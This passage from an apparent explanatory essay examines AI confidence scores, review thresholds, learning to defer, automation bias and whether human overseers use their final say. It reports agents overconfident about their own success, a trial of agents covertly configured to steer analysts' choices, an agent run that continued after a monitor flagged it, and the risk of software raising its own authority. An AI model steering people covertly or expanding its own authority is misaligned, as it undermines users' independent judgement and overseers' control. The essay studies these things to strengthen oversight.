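They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Guessing among four options and reporting 25% confidence each time gives a score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer's 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models.

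The best results are encouraging, but a comparison with one volunteer who had a minute per question shows little about people in general. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 had the joint best score even though it was consistently underconfident, including on questions designed to be unanswerable, such as what colour a particular kiosk in Madrid was on a given day.

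The confidence that small models state can be much less informative. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that have been trained to follow instructions report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Their token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers would do better to use the token probabilities than to ask the model how sure it is.

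### Agents that predict their own success

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports tests of 15 models, released between 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 research questions and 26 customer-service tasks. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones, and Claude models did particularly well. Discrimination improved on the customer-service tasks, but on the research questions it didn't improve noticeably, and in some of the newest models it got worse. Someone using recent agents for such questions could trust their average confidence more than before, but would be no better at spotting which answers were wrong.

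Results are worse on harder tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks, then had a second agent built on the same model estimate whether each solution was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
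| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

The agents' estimates of success were far too high and barely separated good solutions from bad ones. Agreement between the models wasn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. When agents estimated success before coding began, all three models predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

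Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the calibration error for GPT-5.2-Codex from 42 to 30 points, but it lowered the estimates about equally for good and bad solutions. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates reduced the error to 1 point but was no better at identifying the bad solutions. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1-point error even though the score would be of little use to someone deciding which solutions to review.

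These three models date from late 2025, but a newer one was also badly overconfident on a much harder task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed those that were unclear or already solved, leaving 87. The model's average estimated chance of success was 62%, but it resolved only nine, or 10%. A proof-checking program verified the results, although some proofs assumed certain geometric facts.

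The design probably exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that lists only the problems it expects to solve will tend to include those whose difficulty it has underestimated. The study also can't show how accurate the model's estimates below 50% would have been.

The scores still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 71%, though nine successes are too few to measure this precisely. The model resolved four of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with five of the other 70 (7%). A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the highest scores. But the model resolved only three of the nine problems that it rated at 80% or higher.

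## Can high confidence change who decides?

A mathematician can use confidence scores to choose which problems to try first, and a hospital can use them to choose which recommendations a doctor has to check. High confidence can therefore change whether a person sees a case, but only if someone with the authority to do so has already decided that the system may act on cases above a certain score.

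### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose the hospital's drug committee wants the system to carry out some recommendations without a doctor. To work out which ones a doctor should still review, it needs four numbers:

- p, the system's confidence that its recommendation is correct
- L, the loss if the hospital acts on a wrong recommendation
- c, the cost of a review
- h, the probability that the decision is still wrong after the review

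Acting without a review has an expected loss of (1 − p)L. A review has an expected loss of c + hL, because the hospital pays for every review and still suffers the loss when the doctor gets it wrong. A review is therefore better when

(1 − p)L > c + hL,

and dividing both sides by L gives

1 − p > h + c/L.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for software that reads financial documents.

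If a wrong decision costs 1,000, a review costs 5 and the doctor is wrong in 1% of cases, then h + c/L = 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015, so recommendations with less than 98.5% confidence go to the doctor. At 97% confidence, the expected loss is 30 without a review and 15 with one. At 99%, it is 10 without a review and 15 with one, so acting immediately is better.

### The threshold depends on a judgement about harm

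The committee can measure the cost of a review and the doctor's error rate, but someone has to set the loss by judging how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed or losing an hour of a doctor's time.

| Loss from an error (L) | Threshold for review | Who handles a case at 97%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 94% | The system |
| 200 | 96.5% | The system |
| 1,000 | 98.5% | The doctor |
| 10,000 | 98.95% | The doctor |

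Two committee members could agree on every fact about the system and still disagree about who should handle a case at 97% confidence, because one puts the loss at 200 and the other at 1,000. More test data wouldn't settle this.

The threshold in this example stays below 99% however large the loss, because the doctor herself is wrong in 1% of cases. If an error causes no more loss than a review does, a review is never worthwhile.

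The same system may also need different thresholds for opposite recommendations. If wrongly stopping the blood thinner costs 10,000 and wrongly continuing it costs 500, the threshold is 98.95% for "stop" and 98% for "continue". At 98.5% confidence, only a "stop" recommendation would go to the doctor.

The threshold also depends on whose loss the organisation counts. A wrong refusal of Maria's disability claim might cost the benefits agency only 50 in paperwork, which gives a threshold of 89%. If the agency counted the loss of her home at 20,000, the threshold would be almost 99%.

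Anyone who picks a threshold is also judging how bad an error is compared with a review, even if they don't mean to. With the same review cost and error rate, a 90% threshold is right only if an error costs about 56, which is about 11 times the cost of a review. An engineer who chose 90% because it's a round number has in effect made that judgement.

### What the rule assumes

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated. In the invented results given earlier, the hospital's system was right in only 90% of the cases where it reported 97%. With a loss of 200 per error, the committee would let the system act at 97%, expecting to lose 6 per case instead of 7 with a review, but it would actually lose an average of 20.

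The rule also treats the doctor's error rate as the same for every case, whether or not the system is wrong. A more realistic version is

h = (1 − p)m + pf,

where m is the share of the system's errors that she misses and f is the share of its correct recommendations that she wrongly overturns. Suppose she relies on the same outdated blood sample as the system, so she misses 90% of its errors, but never overturns a correct recommendation. At 97% confidence, h is 0.027. With a loss of 1,000, a review then has an expected loss of 32, compared with 30 for acting immediately, so the rule recommends skipping it.

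A hospital that gives its doctors forty seconds per case makes their reviews worse, and can then cite the poor reviews as a reason to let the system act alone. Before allowing that, the committee should find out what the doctors' error rate would be with enough time and independent information.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that the calculation may need to account for differences in reviewers' skill and the time cases spend in a queue.

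Tiny changes in the scores can also have a large effect if many cases lie close to the threshold. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) describes a test on a language model's answers to mathematics problems, with a threshold of 90%. An adjustment lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516 without changing any of the answers, and the share of answers that could skip review fell from 73% to zero.

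### The reject option and learning to defer

In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow analysed systems with a *reject option*, which lets them decline to classify an uncertain input. His rule was to reject an input when the probability that the best answer is correct falls below 1 minus the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. The hospital's rule is the same if its reviewer never makes mistakes. With a loss of 1,000 for an error and 5 for a review, the threshold is 99.5%.

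Chow's rule depends on how likely the system is to be wrong, but not on which cases the person is good at. A doctor may be excellent with kidney patients and poor with others. In *learning to defer*, which David Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, developers also train the system on people's past decisions, so that it sends a person the cases where the person is likely to do better than the system.

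*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, 2020) describes a problem with the earlier training method. In their experiments, the system learned never to defer. Its measured error fell towards zero during training while the expert's stayed the same, so the expert eventually looked worse in every case.

They tested their own method on photos in 100 categories, with a classifier that was about 79% accurate. A simulated expert was right 94% of the time in some categories and guessed in the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, the method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that relied on confidence scores. Outside that range, the two were about equally accurate. The gain is modest, and real doctors' expertise doesn't divide so neatly into categories they know and categories they don't.

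*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to systems that choose both the expert and the information the expert receives. The hospital's system could send a difficult case to a kidney specialist along with the patient's last ten blood tests. This might prevent some of the information loss described earlier, but choosing what the specialist sees would also give the system more influence.

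### Where the permission comes from

In the hospital, the decision belongs to people, who can delegate some cases to the system, although the phrase "learning to defer" suggests the reverse. Suppose the committee allows the system to withhold the next dose without a doctor whenever its confidence is at least 98.5%. The system can then act at 99%, but only because the committee gave it a standing authorisation, and the confidence threshold is one of the conditions. A laboratory value could be a condition in the same way.

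If the committee withdrew its permission, the system would have to stop acting on its own, even when it was 99% confident. If the committee lowered the threshold to 95%, the system could start acting in cases it previously had to send to a doctor. In both cases the system's authority would change while its confidence stayed the same.

Even when a committee sets the rule, the score determines whether a doctor sees a particular patient, so control over the scores matters a great deal. Suppose a vendor's update raises most scores slightly, and the share of cases handled without a doctor goes from 40% to 80%. The committee hasn't changed its rule, but the system now acts alone twice as often. The committee could prevent this by letting only a tested version of the software act alone and by capping the share of cases it handles that way.

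The threshold also needs to be set by someone with the authority to set it. If the committee approves "automation of high-confidence cases" and a technician later sets the threshold at 90%, the technician has decided which patients a doctor will see.

### Should authority follow the evidence continuously?

A fixed threshold can seem crude. If people let a system act because it acts well, and the evidence of how well it acts changes every day, perhaps its authority should too.

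*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* develops this idea using the weight α described earlier, which blends the AI recommendation with one from a validated reference process. At each step, software updates its estimate of current conditions. It then chooses α by comparing the expected benefit with several penalties. One of these is for giving the AI weight when there is a lot of "Belief-at-Risk":

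BaR = H × (1 + D) × C,

where H is the uncertainty of the current estimate, D is how far the estimate has just shifted, and C is the expected loss.

In this model, changing the AI's reported confidence alone has no effect on the weight. In a replay of historical market data, raising reported confidence from 3% to 23% left the weight at 0.761. This follows almost directly from the design, since the formula that ranks the possible weights doesn't include reported confidence. When the quality of the AI's evidence improved and its reported confidence stayed the same, the weight rose from 0.262 to 0.761.

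The AI's probability estimates about the world count as evidence in the model. The hospital system's 97% could therefore affect the weight if it were the estimated probability that the patient belongs in the high-risk class, but not if it only expressed the system's confidence in its own recommendation.

The model's practical value is less clear. In the replay, the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08 as the AI's evidence improved and its weight rose. The adaptive method ranked well ahead of a simple confidence threshold in simulations, but on an objective that reflects priorities chosen in the paper. The two methods tied on average ranking for investment performance.

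The model also challenges human authorisation less than it first appears to, because the organisation sets the penalties. Raising the penalty for Belief-at-Risk fivefold lowered the weight from 0.746 to 0.539 with the same AI and the same data. The people who approve these settings give a standing authorisation whose limits change according to a formula. If the software could also reduce its own penalties, its authority could grow without anyone's permission.

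Many consequential actions, like stopping a drug, don't allow a compromise between the person's choice and the system's. An employer could follow the system in a randomly chosen 76% of disagreements about dismissals, but it would have trouble justifying that random choice to the people it dismissed. It could more easily defend a confidence threshold that it revises every month.

### One radiologist or two

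A Swedish trial shows how a score can change the amount of human review without eliminating that review. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI, which is the European standard. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a cancer risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

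The score estimates the risk of cancer, so it isn't a confidence score in the usual sense. But a low score has much the same role as high confidence that a mammogram is normal.

Radiologists kept the final decision on whether to recall a woman for further tests. They could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they could also display marks on suspicious areas after first looking at the images. If the software failed to produce a score, the mammogram went through the standard procedure.

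The table combines full-trial results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
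| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They still did about 1.15 readings per woman, so the reduction came almost entirely from dropping the second reader.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. It didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

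*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, breaks down results by score for the roughly 40,000 women screened with AI by July 2022.

| AI score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
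| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

A second reading is therefore much more likely to be useful at a score of 10. Removing the remaining radiologist for scores of 1 to 7 would save about 30,000 readings and, in this group, miss six cancers that radiologists found. Under the review rule, keeping the radiologist is worthwhile if finding one of these cancers at screening is worth more than about 5,000 readings. A health authority would have to make that judgement, because it can't be derived from the AI score.

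Radiologists were instructed to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of this group, according to Hernström and colleagues, so they did more than confirm the system's output. Recalling the whole group automatically would have sent hundreds more women for further tests, most of whom probably didn't have cancer.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning readers by score, because the radiologists also had the scores and marks to help them. All the readings were done at one Swedish centre with one AI system, mostly by experienced radiologists. Some of the 23 additional cancers that hadn't yet spread into surrounding tissue might never have harmed the patient.

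Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, used a high AI score to add human review. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that a case went to a consensus conference if its AI score exceeded a set level, even if neither radiologist had selected it.

### Confident errors never reach a person

Many organisations instead escalate a case to a person when confidence is low. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) tested this with software that looks for surface defects in industrial products, sending every image with less than 90% confidence to a person. The software made two errors in 270 images, and the procedure caught both.

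The 90% threshold sent 237 of the 270 images to people. Both of the software's errors were among the 14 images below 60% confidence, so a 60% threshold would have caught them with far less work. The software was right about all 223 images between 60% and 90%, although its average confidence in them was only 80%. Two errors are too few to show that a 60% threshold would be safe in a factory.

Setting a good confidence threshold takes checked examples. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), an AI system that evaluates other systems' output sends uncertain cases to another model, GPT-6. With 96 checked examples to set the threshold, it typically sent 32% of cases to GPT-6, and the measured risk was 5.2%. With 384 examples, it sent only 13%, and the risk fell to 2.9%.

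If the system escalates only low-confidence recommendations, nobody reviews the wrong ones that have high scores. In the hospital's invented results, the system made 230 errors in 1,000 cases. With a 90% threshold, doctors would see the 500 less confident recommendations, which contain 180 of the errors. The other 50 errors would take effect without review. Raising the threshold to 98% would send all 1,000 cases to the doctors and save no work.

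Something similar can happen in breast screening. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* examined mammograms taken before women received a diagnosis of interval cancer. Only about 45% had a score of 10, so under the MASAI procedure most would have had only one reader. Not all of the lower scores were errors, since some tumours are invisible at screening or grow afterwards. But a newer version of the software improved scores only for cancers that radiologists had already found at screening, raising the share with a score of 10 from 87.1% to 93.5%, and brought no improvement for interval cancers.

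### Random review of high-confidence cases

A partial remedy is for people to review a random sample of the cases they would otherwise not see. Without this review, the hospital has no direct way to find out whether recommendations made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

Suppose the system acts alone on 10,000 recommendations at 99% confidence and doctors review a random 5% of them. If the system is calibrated, they should find about five errors in 500 cases. If they find 25, the system's accuracy is probably closer to 95%, and the committee should raise the threshold or suspend its permission to act alone. The doctors shouldn't be able to tell which cases come from the random sample, because knowing that the system reported 99% could make them less careful.

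Random review is better at measuring errors than at preventing them. A 5% sample catches only about 5% of errors and can easily miss rare ones. If one recommendation in 1,000 is disastrously wrong, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no such case.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) sets the stricter goal of keeping the share of errors that escape review below a chosen limit while reviewing as few cases as possible. This is difficult because an error is found only if someone reviews the case. Confidence scores can reduce the number of reviews needed if they separate right answers from wrong ones. If they don't, people must review about 90% of all cases to keep the share of missed errors below 10%.

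Auditing too few automated cases can increase the total number of cases people review. In *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), software may handle transactions without people only when recent audits provide enough evidence that it is reliable. On one dataset, people reviewed 27.0% of all transactions when they audited 5% of the automated cases, 23.2% when they audited 10%, and 37.6% when they audited 30%. On two other datasets, people reviewed nearly everything at low audit rates because the audits never produced enough evidence to permit automation.

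### Decisions that can and can't be delegated

For decisions that people may delegate, high confidence can change who handles a case. The drug committee could let the system withhold one dose on its own when its confidence is at least 98.5%, and send every other case to a doctor. Doctors would also review a random 5% of the automated cases. A regulator makes a similar choice for a whole class of patients when it approves a medical device that acts without a doctor.

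For non-delegable decisions, high confidence can't change who decides. A Chinese judge has to make the ruling even if a system reports 99.9% confidence. Confidence can still affect how people review cases. If the law reserves Maria's claim for an officer, the agency could use the score to choose which files he reads first, or to add a second officer when the score is low, much as a second radiologist read the riskiest mammograms in the MASAI trial. The agency shouldn't use high confidence to cut his review time to forty seconds, because he would then be making the decision in name only.

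Reserving such decisions for people can lead to more mistakes. If a calibrated system is right on 99.9% of claims and officers who decide for themselves are right on 99%, leaving the decision to officers means about nine more mistakes per 1,000 claims. Officers can avoid many of these by giving the system's recommendation a lot of weight. A legislature could also treat the nine mistakes as a reason to allow the decision to be delegated.

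## Do people with the final say use it?

An officer who has the final say on Maria's claim can correct the system's mistakes only if he rejects its recommendations when they are wrong. As with the police officers in Durham, his acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether he does, so researchers deliberately give people wrong advice and count how often they follow it.

### Wrong ratings for mammograms

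*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 27 radiologists. Each rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Every image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
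| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. The figures compare images with right and wrong suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images with no suggestion. Some of those images may have been hard to rate anyway.

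### Wrong answers to puzzles

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three larger experiments with short reasoning problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

Some participants could consult a chatbot. The researchers had set it to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation for each answer. In the first experiment, with 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. People with it solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it for just over half of the problems, and when it gave them a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 79.8% of the time. They were also more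 confident than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt AI output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's effect, because people often reach the same wrong answer unaided. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The experiments also can't show whether people copied the answer or thought about it and made the same mistake.

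### An agent with a hidden preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), by Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, describes the trial in which people chose their agent's favoured option 86% of the time. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts with experience in causal inference (working out from data what caused what) used Claude Code to assess whether a farm advice programme the researchers had made up was working.

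The analysts had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, each with two reasonable options. The researchers randomly picked the option each agent would favour and didn't tell the analysts. The agent had to argue for its option without distorting the data and change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

Because the assignment was random, an agent with no influence would have matched the analyst's choice about half the time. A match rate of 86% would result if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent by chance in half of them.

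Stating a view first gave analysts only limited protection against the agent's influence. Those who had expressed a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where they came from. A written explanation, like the one Wisconsin judges must give when they use a risk score, may therefore make borrowed arguments look like independent reasoning.

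The trial measured whether the agent influenced analysts, not whether they accepted wrong advice. An analyst who switched between two defensible options after hearing a good argument may have been reasonable to do so. The agent also had less effect on the final recommendation. When it leaned towards expanding the programme, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it didn't. With only 50 analysts, that gap could easily be due to chance.

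UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* notes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the trial used a single task and that the researchers had deliberately configured the agents to take sides. An ordinary agent may push less hard, but it may also lean the same way for every user, which could tilt thousands of analyses in one direction. The random assignment prevented this in the trial.

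### Studies that found no special deference to machines

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias and didn't find it. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants; the last group were civil servants. Some participants received a prediction from an algorithm, while others received an equivalent one from a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

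This is compatible with the mammogram results, because the studies tested different things. Dratsch and colleagues didn't test whether radiologists would have followed a senior colleague's wrong rating just as often. If people accept too much advice from any apparent expert, replacing the AI system with a human adviser won't make the decision-maker more independent. The Dutch civil servants may also have been unusually wary, since they took part shortly after a scandal over an algorithm the authorities had used to detect childcare benefit fraud.

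Some people barely use the AI help they are offered. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people who had no access to it.

### What a displayed confidence score does

Thomas Dratsch has suggested that showing users the probability of each output could reduce automation bias, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Experiments testing this idea have had mixed results.

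An early study is *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy. Participants predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI model. When they could see the model's confidence, they followed it more often when its confidence was high and less often when it was low, as intended, but their decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the model lacks. Knowing that the model is unsure doesn't help a person find the right answer if she has no better information.

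Expressing doubt in words worked better in a later experiment. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers opened with a first-person expression of doubt, participants agreed with them less and were right more often, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

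These benefits depend on the AI's confidence score matching how often it is right. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance, and Decision Efficacy* (2024), by Jingshu Li and colleagues, reports that miscalibrated scores made people's decisions worse and that people found the miscalibration hard to notice. Telling people about the miscalibration helped them notice it, but they then relied on the AI too little, and their decisions didn't improve.

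Suppose a doctor's system reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. She might see only ten such recommendations in a month, and she couldn't tell from one error among them that the confidence score is wrong. So the hospital has to check the scores before it displays them.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on how the American health insurer Cigna reviewed some claims. A system called PxDx flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis. A company doctor then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

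Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost services and matches codes without using AI, and that the review doesn't deny anyone care because it happens after treatment. Patients could appeal, although ProPublica cited an internal estimate that only about 5% would.

If Cigna is right about the technology, the case is about a simple rule rather than AI, but it still shows that a doctor can sign off with almost no review. A doctor can't read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so whoever wrote the list of accepted tests in effect made the decision. Such a list may be a good basis for denying a claim, but then the insurer should defend the list instead of presenting each denial as a doctor's judgement.

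Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed, without finding that Cigna broke the law.

### Oversight that protects the system

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies expect. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check seems to answer the objections to them.

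The second point matters most when an agency would otherwise have rejected the system. Suppose the benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 8% of claims, too many for the agency to let it decide alone. The agency adds an officer to sign each refusal and puts the software into use. If the officer catches one wrong refusal in ten, 7.2% of claims are still wrongly refused.

The officer may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which discusses cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator in a *moral crumple zone* absorbs the blame for a failure in a system she had little control over, protecting the system's reputation. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*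 applies the idea to people who approve AI output, and warns that blaming them may be unfair and may leave the underlying fault unfixed.

One reply is that these cases show bad arrangements, not that human authority is impossible. *The Straits Times* gives the example of airline pilots, who have worked with automation for decades. There were disasters, but airlines learned to train pilots in how each automated mode works and fails, and to have them occasionally fly by hand to keep their skills.

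Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, supports part of this reply. About half of the participants received 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%, and they followed its right answers slightly more often. So they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. But they still accepted most of the wrong answers, and few workplaces can tell people that quickly whether a decision was correct.

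Green accepts that oversight might work, but before an agency adopts an algorithm, he wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. Someone who blames oversight's failures on bad arrangements could accept that demand. They would still disagree with Green about what to do while the evidence is missing. Green would have the agency wait, which is safer for decisions like Maria's, because officers can keep making them without the software until the testing is done.

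### What makes refusal possible

Most obviously, people need time to use their final say. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. When the chatbot they consulted was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one in about 6% of cases, compared with roughly 18% without the time limit. But people with unlimited time still adopted about three-quarters of the wrong answers, so more time isn't enough by itself.

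The person also needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. A doctor who sees only "stop the drug, 97%" can refuse only on a hunch. If she opens the record and finds that the last blood sample is six days old, she can give a reason for refusing. A second copy of the same data isn't independent evidence, as the strike on the school in Minab may illustrate.

Competence made a clear difference among the radiologists, though the least experienced staff often get the most help from AI. Competence can also fade. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy, the examination of the body with a camera, in which doctors who repeatedly deferred to AI became worse at diagnosing without it. A hospital could follow the airlines' approach and have doctors decide some cases without the system.

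Laboratory experiments can't easily test protection for people who reject an AI's recommendations, because a volunteer has no job to lose. One sensible rule is to require the same justification for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting it. If an officer has to write a page for each override and nothing for each acceptance, accepting saves him time. Managers could also review overrides and acceptances together, so that an officer who wrongly accepts a recommendation to deny benefits faces the same questions as one who wrongly overrides it.

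Researchers have tested the last measure, which is to record a judgement before seeing the AI output. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs with 199 participants. One design required people to decide for themselves before the AI's suggestion appeared. Designs of this kind reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions more than adding explanations did, but participants liked them less.

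*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from a test of 19 veterinary radiologists who examined X-rays with AI support. Those who first recorded a provisional answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording a judgement first can make people more independent without making them better at spotting the AI's errors. But it does show how often the AI changed someone's mind, as a judge's provisional sentence would.

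### Fifty seeded flaws among 5,000 proposals

An organisation can test whether reviewers catch errors by mixing proposals with deliberate mistakes into their ordinary work. Pistillo and colleagues recommend this for the decisions that AI companies reserve for people, and point to American precedents. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results the testers know but don't reveal.

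In the hospital, two wards could each receive 5,000 recommendations about blood thinners, 50 of them with flaws planted on purpose, such as another patient's blood results. If a doctor approves a flawed recommendation, the software has to block the order before it reaches the patient.

| Result | Ward A | Ward B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendations refused | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 200 of 5,000 (4%) |
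| Seeded flaws refused | 45 of 50 (90%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Genuine recommendations refused | 155 of 4,950 | 195 of 4,950 |

Both wards have the same override rate, but the doctors on ward A caught nine times as many seeded flaws. The raw rate is misleading because it counts good and bad refusals equally. It also changes with the quality of the system. If the vendor halves the system's errors, careful doctors should refuse less often, and a manager who sets a target of 4% would be asking them to overturn good recommendations.

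The test also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors doctors catch. Suppose specialists check a random sample and conclude that 2% of the genuine recommendations are wrong, or 99 on each ward. If doctors catch real errors as often as seeded ones, ward A catches about 89 of the 99 and ward B about 10. About 185 of ward B's 195 refusals of genuine recommendations would then be mistakes, compared with about 66 of ward A's 155.

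Counting these mistaken refusals matters because a doctor who refused everything would catch all 50 seeded flaws. Because the sample is small, ward A's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The test clearly distinguishes ward A from ward B, but it couldn't distinguish ward A from a ward that scored 80%.

The seeded flaws have to resemble real ones. Doctors may notice another patient's name at once but miss a subtle drug interaction, so the hospital should report results for each type of flaw. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeding also raises the number of flawed recommendations on each ward from 99 to 149, which may inflate detection further by making doctors more alert than usual.

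Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review what AI companies' automatic monitors flag. Anthropic has said it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

Using the final say means acting on a problem as well as noticing it. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A test that recorded only whether someone spotted the problem would count this as a success.

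### Non-delegable junctures

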